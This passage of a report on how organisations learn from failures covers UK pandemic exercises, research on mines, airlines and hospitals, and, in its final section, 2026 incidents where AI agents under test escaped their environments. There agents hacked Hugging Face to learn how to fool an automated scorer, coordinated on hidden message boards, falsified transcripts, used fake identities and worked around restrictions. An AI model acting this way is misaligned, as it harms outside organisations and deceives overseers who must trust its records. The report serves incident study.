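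Officials blamed a lack of staff. From 2018 the government moved people from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal on the scheduled date. But Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of important medicines.

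These benefits were real, but Yellowhammer does not fully explain the delay. Officials had planned to finish the post-Cygnus work in early 2018, but by that April, before the no-deal planning expanded, ministers were already setting out another 12 months of it. The interruption was not unusual, since the Cabinet Office had shifted resources between competing demands in at least 32 emergencies since 2009. If staff stop preparing for one emergency whenever another arrives, they need a way to make sure the work resumes.

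The United States had a similar backlog. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had made 115 recommendations to HHS since 2007 about leading the response to health emergencies. The Fiscal Times reported that 72 of them were still open during the pandemic.

### Nobody answerable for closing them

The cabinet subcommittee that ordered the post-Cygnus work did not meet again after February 2017. The board responsible for the work, which officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health jointly chaired, did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The corresponding board in Wales appears to have waited for the UK government to update the 2011 national influenza strategy, which the government had not done by the time the pandemic began.

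On paper, someone was always responsible for carrying out the lessons. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had been reassured to hear of a structure with the resources to do the work. He seems to have concluded from the existence of a board that the problem was under control, but the board was about to stop meeting for a year. The British officials who were supposed to carry out the lessons also reported on their own progress, whereas INPO's reviewers go back to a nuclear plant to check whether its managers have acted.

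Few outsiders could have noticed that the work had lapsed. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils responsible for social care, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court, and did not learn of Exercise Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed councils' planning. Publishing the reports might also have made it awkward for ministers to let the work lapse, though the Inquiry could only suggest the failure to publish as a possible cause of the inaction.

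The Inquiry concluded that holding exercises and writing reports had become ends in themselves. It believed that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had properly acted on the lessons. That judgement about preparation is reasonable, but we can't infer from it how many lives would have been saved, because nobody had tested whether the measures would work at the scale of COVID-19.

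### Countries that prepared after SARS and MERS

South Korea and Taiwan are the usual examples of countries that learned from earlier outbreaks. After the MERS outbreak of 2015, South Korea added hospital beds for isolation and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It detected COVID-19 in January 2020 and rapidly isolated people who might spread it. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, traced and quarantined people within days of their possible exposure and restricted travel early.

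The preparations that the Inquiry describes in both countries followed real outbreaks rather than simulations. People had fallen ill and died, but few enough that each country could recover and prepare. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths. It could have learned from the other countries' experience with almost no harm to its own population, and the missing paper on South Korea was meant to help it do so. In September 2020 the health department admitted that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood the Asian response more fully.

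The two success stories do not prove that countries learn from suffering an outbreak. The Inquiry's account of them relies heavily on a witness statement by Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018, and it does not separate the effect of past outbreaks from other differences between the countries. Countries can also learn the wrong lesson from a real outbreak. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was mild, and the Inquiry found that it gave British governments a false sense of security. An official review in 2010 had warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner.

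In March 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, staff ran an exercise to test whether four English hospital centres could handle several Ebola patients at once, and found serious difficulties. Soon afterwards the health service set up a programme for highly dangerous infections, which included four new centres for airborne diseases. The exercise was only partly responsible for this change, because three real Ebola cases had also reached Britain. Each new centre had just two beds, so they were useful for a small outbreak but not for a pandemic.

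### Exercise Pegasus

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise, and within six months an action plan that names the body responsible for each step. Naming those bodies would address the failure after Exercise Alice, when nobody was assigned the actions.

Britain held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic simulation so far, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. Thousands of people from every government department and all four nations took part. According to the ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), the disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, and the three days covered its emergence, attempts to contain it and attempts to limit the damage. Pegasus corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus, which had simulated influenza and had not started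 at the beginning of the outbreak. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026.

In March 2026 the UK government published its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy and drew on early findings from Pegasus. The strategy is supported by about £1 billion in health protection spending and sets out how to improve the country's capabilities by 2030. It is not an operational plan for responding to a pandemic, and Cygnus participants had found ten years earlier that the country lacked one.

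The government promised to publish a full report on Pegasus in winter 2026. That roughly fits the Inquiry's three-month limit if the three months run from the end of the recovery phase. If they run from the last of the three days in 2025, the report was due by the end of January 2026.

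## How well organisations learn from near misses and from others' failures

The histories of Cygnus, Davis-Besse and Route 4 show what people did with particular warnings, but not how often warnings help. Some researchers have therefore studied industries with hundreds of recorded failures to see whether organisations had fewer accidents after a failure of their own, a near miss or a failure elsewhere. They mostly found that accidents fell afterwards, but the size of the effect varies enormously, and some of it may be a statistical artefact rather than a result of learning.

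### Coal mines

The clearest figures come from American coal mines. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University used federal records from 1983 to 2006 to estimate how earlier accidents changed a mine's chance of a fatal one. The sample included 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. BYU News reports the main estimates in *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*.

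| Earlier event | Fall in the chance of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% | Two years, then faded and was gone after about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident at another American mine | 2.5% to 3% | Stronger after three or four years, then faded |

If the estimates are right, most of the benefit went to mines where nobody had died, because the effect on each was small but there were thousands of them. American mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a fall of 2.5% to 3% for one year prevents about one accident. An average mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years, so an 85% fall for two years at the mine where the accident happened prevents about 0.007 accidents, or 0.07 if that mine is ten times as dangerous as average.

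The estimate for other mines is less secure, because a disaster can also lead to new regulations. Madsen thought this probably explained why the effect grew after three or four years. He could not tell from his data how the mines had learned, but he suggested that a death reminds miners how dangerous the work is, and that this awareness is lost as people change jobs. Staff turnover was 37% a year. If everyone was equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people who had been at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later, which fits how quickly the effect disappeared.

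### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

In *Failing to Learn* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai analysed more than 4,600 orbital rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and found that organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while past successes brought no similar improvement.

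They also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, 70% and 4% would remain after three years. These estimates are based on how strongly past launches still predict the results of new ones, not on tests of what engineers remembered.

Madsen and Desai based their predictions on each organisation's running totals of successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a paper about research methods, tested this kind of calculation on random data. Each invented data set contained 1,000 attempts, every one with a 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In most of the data sets, the calculation still produced a statistically significant result in which past failures seemed to make new ones less likely.

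The attempts an organisation makes after its third failure, up to and including its fourth, must be a run of successes followed by one failure. That failure always comes when the total of past successes is at its highest for the group, so the calculation links additional successes to higher risk. Because the true risk is constant, something must offset this false effect. The only other variable is the total of past failures, so past failures appear to reduce risk.

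The launch study reported that failures helped and successes did not, a pattern that random data also produce. Its result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, though not refuted, since Madsen and Desai's full model included other variables that may reduce the problem.

A study of American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, by the team that ran the random-data test, found what looked like strong learning from patients' deaths when it used the usual method. But the apparent effect was about twice as large when the team assigned the deaths at random. The team then used a safer method, checking whether a death within a day of one transplant changed the risk for the next patient at the same centre. Across more than 111,000 transplants, they found no sign of improvement. The next patient's risk was, if anything, about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with a normal risk of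 just over 1%, though the estimate was imprecise.

They also checked the ten previous transplants and found little connection beyond the most recent one. Transplants at the same centre were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them took roughly three months. A centre that needed six months to change its procedures would therefore appear to have learned nothing.

### Airlines and the variety of causes

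Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, investigated whether airlines learn more from repeated mishaps of the same kind or from mishaps of many different kinds. They studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An incident was an event that affected or could have affected safety but wasn't serious enough to count as an accident.

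Two coders read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, poor maintenance and turbulence. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of each event's causes with the formula −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An event with a single cause scores 0, while one with four causes in different categories scores 1.39. They compared each airline's yearly rate of accidents and incidents with its scores over the previous three years, giving more weight to recent events. They also controlled for factors such as the airline's size, age and profits.

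Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in the variety of causes within individual events went with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. When they measured variety across all of an airline's events together, the difference was 1.66. A similar increase in the number of past events went with a fall of only about 0.2.

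An airline executive gave an example of how varied accidents might help a company learn. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing and had an accident, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the engines' drive covers, so both engines lost oil in flight. The two events seemed unrelated until the company investigated further and found that everyone had been hurrying to depart on time. After either accident alone, the airline could have blamed one careless person. By contrast, repeated events with a particular cause did not make that cause less common later, except when it was the event's only cause.

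This study is less vulnerable to the statistical trap because it counted only events from the previous three years and did not compare failures with successes. But it has other weaknesses. Airlines with varied accidents later had fewer recorded pilot errors, but Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledged that investigators may simply have become less inclined to blame the pilot.

The 12 largest airlines, however, gained nothing measurable from variety in their own mishaps. They seemed to learn from the rest of the industry instead, but the evidence is thin. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the industry's experience by the total miles all airlines had flown. That total rises every year, so its measured effect would also include the effects of better aircraft and stricter rules.

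### Other people's failures

Studies of banks and railways give more direct evidence of vicarious learning. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, tested whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks or thrifts (savings institutions) had failed or nearly failed. Their 2000 paper on the same subject covered 1984 to 1998.

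In one study, banks benefited more from the troubles of nearby banks than from those of distant ones. Other banks' near-failures helped more than their outright failures, but there was no such difference between thrifts' near-failures and failures. A bank that recovers may be more useful to others because they can see how it fixed its mistake as well as what the mistake was, and its managers are still around to talk about it.

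Survival is an imperfect measure of learning, because a bank can also benefit from a rival's failure by taking over its customers. Gaining customers cannot so easily explain why near-failures have a stronger effect than failures, since a rival that nearly fails stays in business.

*Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), by Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin, uses accident costs to measure learning at the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. It compares each railway's accident rate with its "aspiration level", the rate it would regard as acceptable. Railways close to their aspiration level learned mainly from their own experience. When a railway's rate moved away from that level, the railway benefited less from its own accidents and more from those of others. Baum and Dahlin took this to mean that companies make small adjustments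 while things are going as expected, and search more widely when they aren't.

This study also used the questionable statistical method. The method can mislead mainly when researchers use an organisation's own record to explain that same record, so the result on other railways' accidents should be less affected.

Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to the same industry and period in *My Accident or Yours*, and reported that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and did so through outside agencies. An agency investigated an accident and made recommendations, or found a pattern across many accidents and changed the rules. Dahlin and Baum concluded that failures "are too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own."

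If a regulator orders every railway to replace a faulty part, accidents will fall even at companies where nobody has read the investigation. The regulator learned from the investigation, and those companies only followed its order. That is good enough for safety, but it requires a regulator with the authority to give the order.

### Failures that disappear

People can't learn from failures they never see. In 2003 the organisation theorist Jerker Denrell used the term "undersampling of failure" for the bias that results when managers study the companies around them, which are mostly the ones that survived.

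Suppose 100 firms adopt a cautious practice and each earns 5% a year. Another 100 adopt a risky practice, and 70 of them earn 10% while 30 lose everything. A year later, a consultant compares the 170 surviving firms, correctly finds that those using the risky practice earned twice as much, and recommends it. This is terrible advice, because the risky practice's average return is a loss of 23% when the bankrupt firms are included.

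This bias is smaller where records include companies that did not survive. Federal agencies recorded the coal mine deaths that Madsen analysed and the airline accidents that Haunschild and Sullivan analysed, including those at companies that later closed. The evidence for learning from others therefore comes largely from industries where failure is unusually hard to hide, and it may not apply where companies' failures go unnoticed.

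### When a near miss reassures

People seldom investigate a success, even when it depended on luck. In 2002 the space shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of insulating foam during launch but came home safely, and NASA made only a minimal investigation. The following year *Columbia* was less lucky and was lost to the same problem. Within months, strategy+business recounts, investigators had gone through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews.

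Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this habit on students and on NASA's employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss in which luck prevented failure, or a failure. The ratings were similar after a success and a near miss, but significantly different after a failure.

The effect also influenced what people chose to do next. In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data about failures, but told only one group about earlier near misses. People who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggested that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations (things went fine last time) while the estimate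 comes from deliberate reasoning, so one can change without the other.

It can be rational to worry less after getting through danger unharmed, but usually only a little. If an engineer thinks a part is equally likely to fail on 1 flight in 10 or on 1 in 100, the average risk is 5.5%. After three flights without a failure, that estimate should fall to 4.9%. A near miss is worse news than an uneventful flight, because if one safeguard failed and only luck prevented an accident, the safeguard is less reliable than it seemed.

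Organisations can make the same mistake for years. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel sure they have learned from experience but have misunderstood what caused the result. This happens easily when almost any action would have succeeded. If a safeguard matters on only 1 flight in 1,000, a crew that skips it will nearly always land safely and may decide that it is unnecessary. Companies also promote managers whose projects succeeded, which leaves some top executives too confident that they can control risk.

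*Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, makes a similar point about ordinary life. Most people have never had a serious accident, so precautions seem pointless from their own experience. Until something bad happens, most people see a near miss as a false alarm.

People who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, according to further research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin that the security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). The researchers call this a "resilient" near miss, and call one that people see as a disaster that almost happened "vulnerable". For example, a storm that leaves a house untouched reassures the owner, but the owner may buy insurance if the same storm drops a tree on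 their empty car.

Airlines seem to behave in much the same way. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which is designed for counts of rare events and compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines don't distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger.

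Obvious danger also attracts regulators and investigators, whose pressure may partly explain why the airlines improved. The airlines did not measurably benefit from the less alarming events. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. He thought they concentrated on risks that had already caused accidents and might be missing those that had not done so yet. The reviewers of close encounters around Washington had a similar blind spot, because they mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule.

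Certain reminders can reduce this misreading. In later experiments, both business students and NASA managers were more critical of near misses when reminded that they would have to account for their decisions, that a project was important or that their organisation disliked risk. In NASA's records of unmanned missions, staff reported more near misses when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when the stakes were higher. It is harder to establish whether noticing and reporting more warnings led to fewer failed missions.

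### Hospitals and the aviation model

Hospitals borrowed the idea of incident reporting from aviation. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has since measured how much harm hospitals' systems miss, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Inspectors identified cases where hospital care had harmed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, and then checked whether the hospitals had recorded them.

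| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Hospitals that supplied information | 189 | 154 |
| Systems counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Harmful events captured | 14% | About 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

The share rose, but we can't tell how much hospitals improved, because the later report also counted surveillance systems that don't depend on staff filing a report.

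Hospitals said that staff left events unreported mainly because they misunderstood what was reportable, rather than because they feared punishment, the obstacle that aviation's system was built to remove. HealthExec's *OIG*, a news report on the 2012 findings, says that staff did not regard 61% of the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported that time. Staff had reported two of the 18 most serious events, which caused death or permanent disability. The later survey found the same misunderstanding. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and another 18% were events that the hospital did not normally record.

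All of these were cases of actual harm. Near misses leave no injured patient, so hospitals probably miss even more of them.

Few of the reports led to changes. According to the inspectors' figures, quoted in Paul Levy's *Tracking Adverse Events* (2012), hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed a policy after five. Since the reporting systems had captured only 14% of harmful events, fewer than 2 in 100 led to a policy change. That is a very low number, even though not every injury calls for a policy change.

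Carl Macrae, who studies safety in aviation and healthcare, argued in 2016 that hospitals had copied airlines' incident reporting but lost much of what airlines do with the reports. Airline safety staff treat a report as the start of an inquiry and look especially for risks they had not understood. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible, often treated the number of reports as a measure of safety, and ended up with more reports than they could investigate. Macrae had described the part that is harder to copy in an earlier book about airline investigators. According to a review on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, this part includes the rules of thumb that help experienced investigators judge what a brief departure from normal means.

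Macrae's criticism that there were too many reports and the inspectors' finding that there were too few can both be right. A hospital can collect thousands of reports about minor matters and still have no record of a patient who died because of a mistake.

Hospitals have also struggled to share lessons with each other. In 2005, Congress passed a law to improve patient safety nationally, largely through organisations that gather and analyse information from many hospitals. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the resulting programme had fallen short in helping hospitals learn on a national scale. Hospitals must also report some kinds of harm to federal or state authorities, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported few of the events they had recorded.

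### Where researchers could measure learning

Researchers found the clearest improvements after failures that nobody could overlook, in industries where an outside agency recorded each failure and could often require changes. Less obvious events had much weaker effects. A minor accident at a coal mine lowered the risk by less than a tenth as much as a fatal one, and airlines did not improve after near misses that looked harmless. This is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on near misses alone, because the best results followed fatal accidents.

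The industries also had enough failures to count before and after the lesson. All these studies needed that, because they measure learning by how the number of failures changed afterwards. None of them observed a catastrophe that a warning had prevented, and a failure that nobody survives would leave no later failures to count.

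## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 became known

Researchers could measure learning in mines and airlines because they had years of failures to count. The record for AI agents is too short for that, but several incidents in 2026 have detailed timelines. The timelines show who noticed each failure, how long the people affected took to find out, and what other organisations did when they heard.

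In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had already seen several warnings, but they connected the break-in to their own agents only after Hugging Face announced it.

### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI described the warnings in a technical report on 26 August. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet in a way the company had not intended and were leaving one another messages on an internal server. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the evaluation need not stop.

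In early July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the server, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The next day they told the software's supplier about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

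These events were precursors of the break-in, and staff noticed all three. But the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or why the messages mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier understood the danger but did not get his company to act.

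### Two companies investigating the same break-in

The agents did most of the damage at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Its security team cut off their access on the 13th, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Three days later, Hugging Face publicly disclosed in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

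Hugging Face had caught the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. It also used AI to analyze more than 17,000 logged actions in hours rather than days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and advised others to have one ready before an incident.

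On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents' activity inside its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They called Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

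Hugging Face's openness therefore helped OpenAI confirm the connection, but did not prompt it to suspect its own agents. If the agents had done nothing more after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out, unless Hugging Face had traced the server name first.

### Six days on site

OpenAI published its account in stages. In late July it added seven bullet points to its original announcement. At the same time, Hugging Face released a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference on 5 August, and OpenAI published its own 37-page report three weeks later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's.

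OpenAI also invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.
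- The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of these terms.
- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

There is a good case for this arrangement. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps. The researchers could also say in the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported no such removals beyond those marked in the text.

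The researchers also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to their test, as many people had thought. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so hiding them better would not have removed the motive. The researchers also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Investigators of AI incidents therefore have to consider whether an agent has altered the records, a problem that air crash investigators don't normally have with flight recorders.

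But the researchers' remit excluded much of what other companies needed to know, including how staff had handled the alert on 27 June and whether the new safeguards would work. OpenAI hired other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and help identify improvements. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had asked in July for a wider investigation, in which outside researchers would find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies dealt with the causes.

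Critics compared the terms unfavourably with those of the NTSB, which doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash. METR acknowledged a conflict, because it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It said this had influenced some decisions during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. Any body that depends on invitations will face the same pressure. METR still thought the investigation set an excellent precedent, and it was better than relying on OpenAI's account alone.

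### Other organisations check their own tests

Developers had known for some time that agents could misbehave in this way. A METR report in May 2026 described 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and information for the report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 21 cases from Anthropic's published safety documents and warned that companies might have missed or withheld much worse ones.

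After OpenAI's announcement, other developers also reported break-ins. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had compromised real companies' systems. Meta disclosed one the following week. Martin (2026) traced these incidents to Irregular, a contractor that had also tested OpenAI's models, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another error, in which its engineers invented a company for a test and later discovered that the name matched a real domain.

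These disclosures had a common cause, which Irregular called "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". They may therefore not be examples of vicarious learning from OpenAI, although the timing fits, because a contractor that finds such an error can warn every client directly. Irregular was also best placed to know how many clients the error had affected, but it declined to say whether there were others.

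The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident, which began four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

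AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and conceded that it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, and later began auditing past tests for similar behaviour. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI acknowledged the AISI and Irregular incidents on the day AISI published its account.

### Cases that outsiders found

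In early September, people outside OpenAI revealed that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months. The period was probably shorter, because the wiki activity ran from 24 May to 22 June. Still, OpenAI could have warned others well before September.

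On 23 September, researchers led by Transluce, an AI research organisation, published more evidence in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They had searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses and found that agents working on ordinary research tasks had tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government health institute. They saw no sign that the attempts had succeeded. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed attempts, on an American education database and Canada's national archives.

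Also on 23 September, the Australian prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database lists this breach as unauthorised access during a research task. The breach took place in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

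More victims spoke up in October. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits and sent its sites millions of automated requests (Markovic, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests*).

OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases are useful to other developers. But in late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Many of those may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell because the companies decide which ones to describe.

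On 9 October Anthropic published its own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The review reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one of the company's smaller models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported.

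### How long the news took

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who ran the agents, and when they noticed | When those affected learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki | 24 May to 22 June | OpenAI, apparently well before September | Unclear | Early September |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, date unclear | September | 23 September |
| Hugging Face | Mainly 11 to 13 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Noticed by 13 July; learned the source on 20 July | 16 July; source on 21 July |
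| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, about two months later | About two months later | October |
| Public software project | 25 to 28 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub, the site hosting the project, before AISI published | By early September |
| Epoch AI's website | October | Trajectory Labs, partly during the tests | By 13 November | 13 November |

The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in sooner than of any other case in the table, largely because Hugging Face had good security staff and itself announced the attack. The Philadelphia police had little reason to investigate a message that looked like spam. An affected party that noticed nothing depended on the AI company to find the incident and report it.

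Each delay also meant that other organisations learned later. OpenAI called Hugging Face 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access that staff noticed in May. A warning in May or June might have led Anthropic, Meta and AISI to check their test environments earlier.

### When both sides publish

The most complete exchange of information involved two small organisations: Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models for others, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In October, a Trajectory Labs evaluation sent agents to Epoch AI's website. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access any private data.

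Both organisations published reports on 13 November, which Neely (2026) summarises in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. When staff redirected the agents to a local copy of Epoch's site, the agents twice found their way back to the real one. Trajectory admitted that its supervision had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent from website owners beforehand, watch the tests as they run, and report fully afterwards.

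Neely points out that no regulator required either report. He argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That probably helped, since a company is less likely to leave out an embarrassing fact if the victim can supply it. Hugging Face's report put similar pressure on OpenAI. But this works only if the victim knows about the incident and has the time and skill to write it up, which the volunteers who run an old wiki may lack.

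### Changes in practice

People or monitoring tools eventually noticed all these events, and investigators could reconstruct many of them in detail. The weak points came afterwards, in telling the people affected and the rest of the industry. Companies mostly did this when they chose to, or after someone else had found the evidence. (Legal duties to report now cover some incidents.)

OpenAI says it now uses AI to monitor the reasoning and actions of models in many more of its tests and training runs. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem in another 30. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The rule about pausing may matter more than the faster alert, because the alert on 27 June worked but staff let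 the evaluation continue.

The companies also took steps that disrupted their own work. OpenAI stopped all work with the model most responsible for the break-in on 25 July, and by late September it had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. After its October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Cable and colleagues found agent activity similar to the earlier cases as late as 16 September, though they could not link all of it to OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that the activity may have included an attack on a cryptocurrency exchange that month.

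Trajectory's test also repeated a known mistake. In October, it gave an impossible task to agents that could reach the real internet. METR had already published its finding that the agents looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks, and AISI had publicly warned that nearly impossible tasks seem to push models towards breaking rules.

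## Rules and channels for reporting AI incidents

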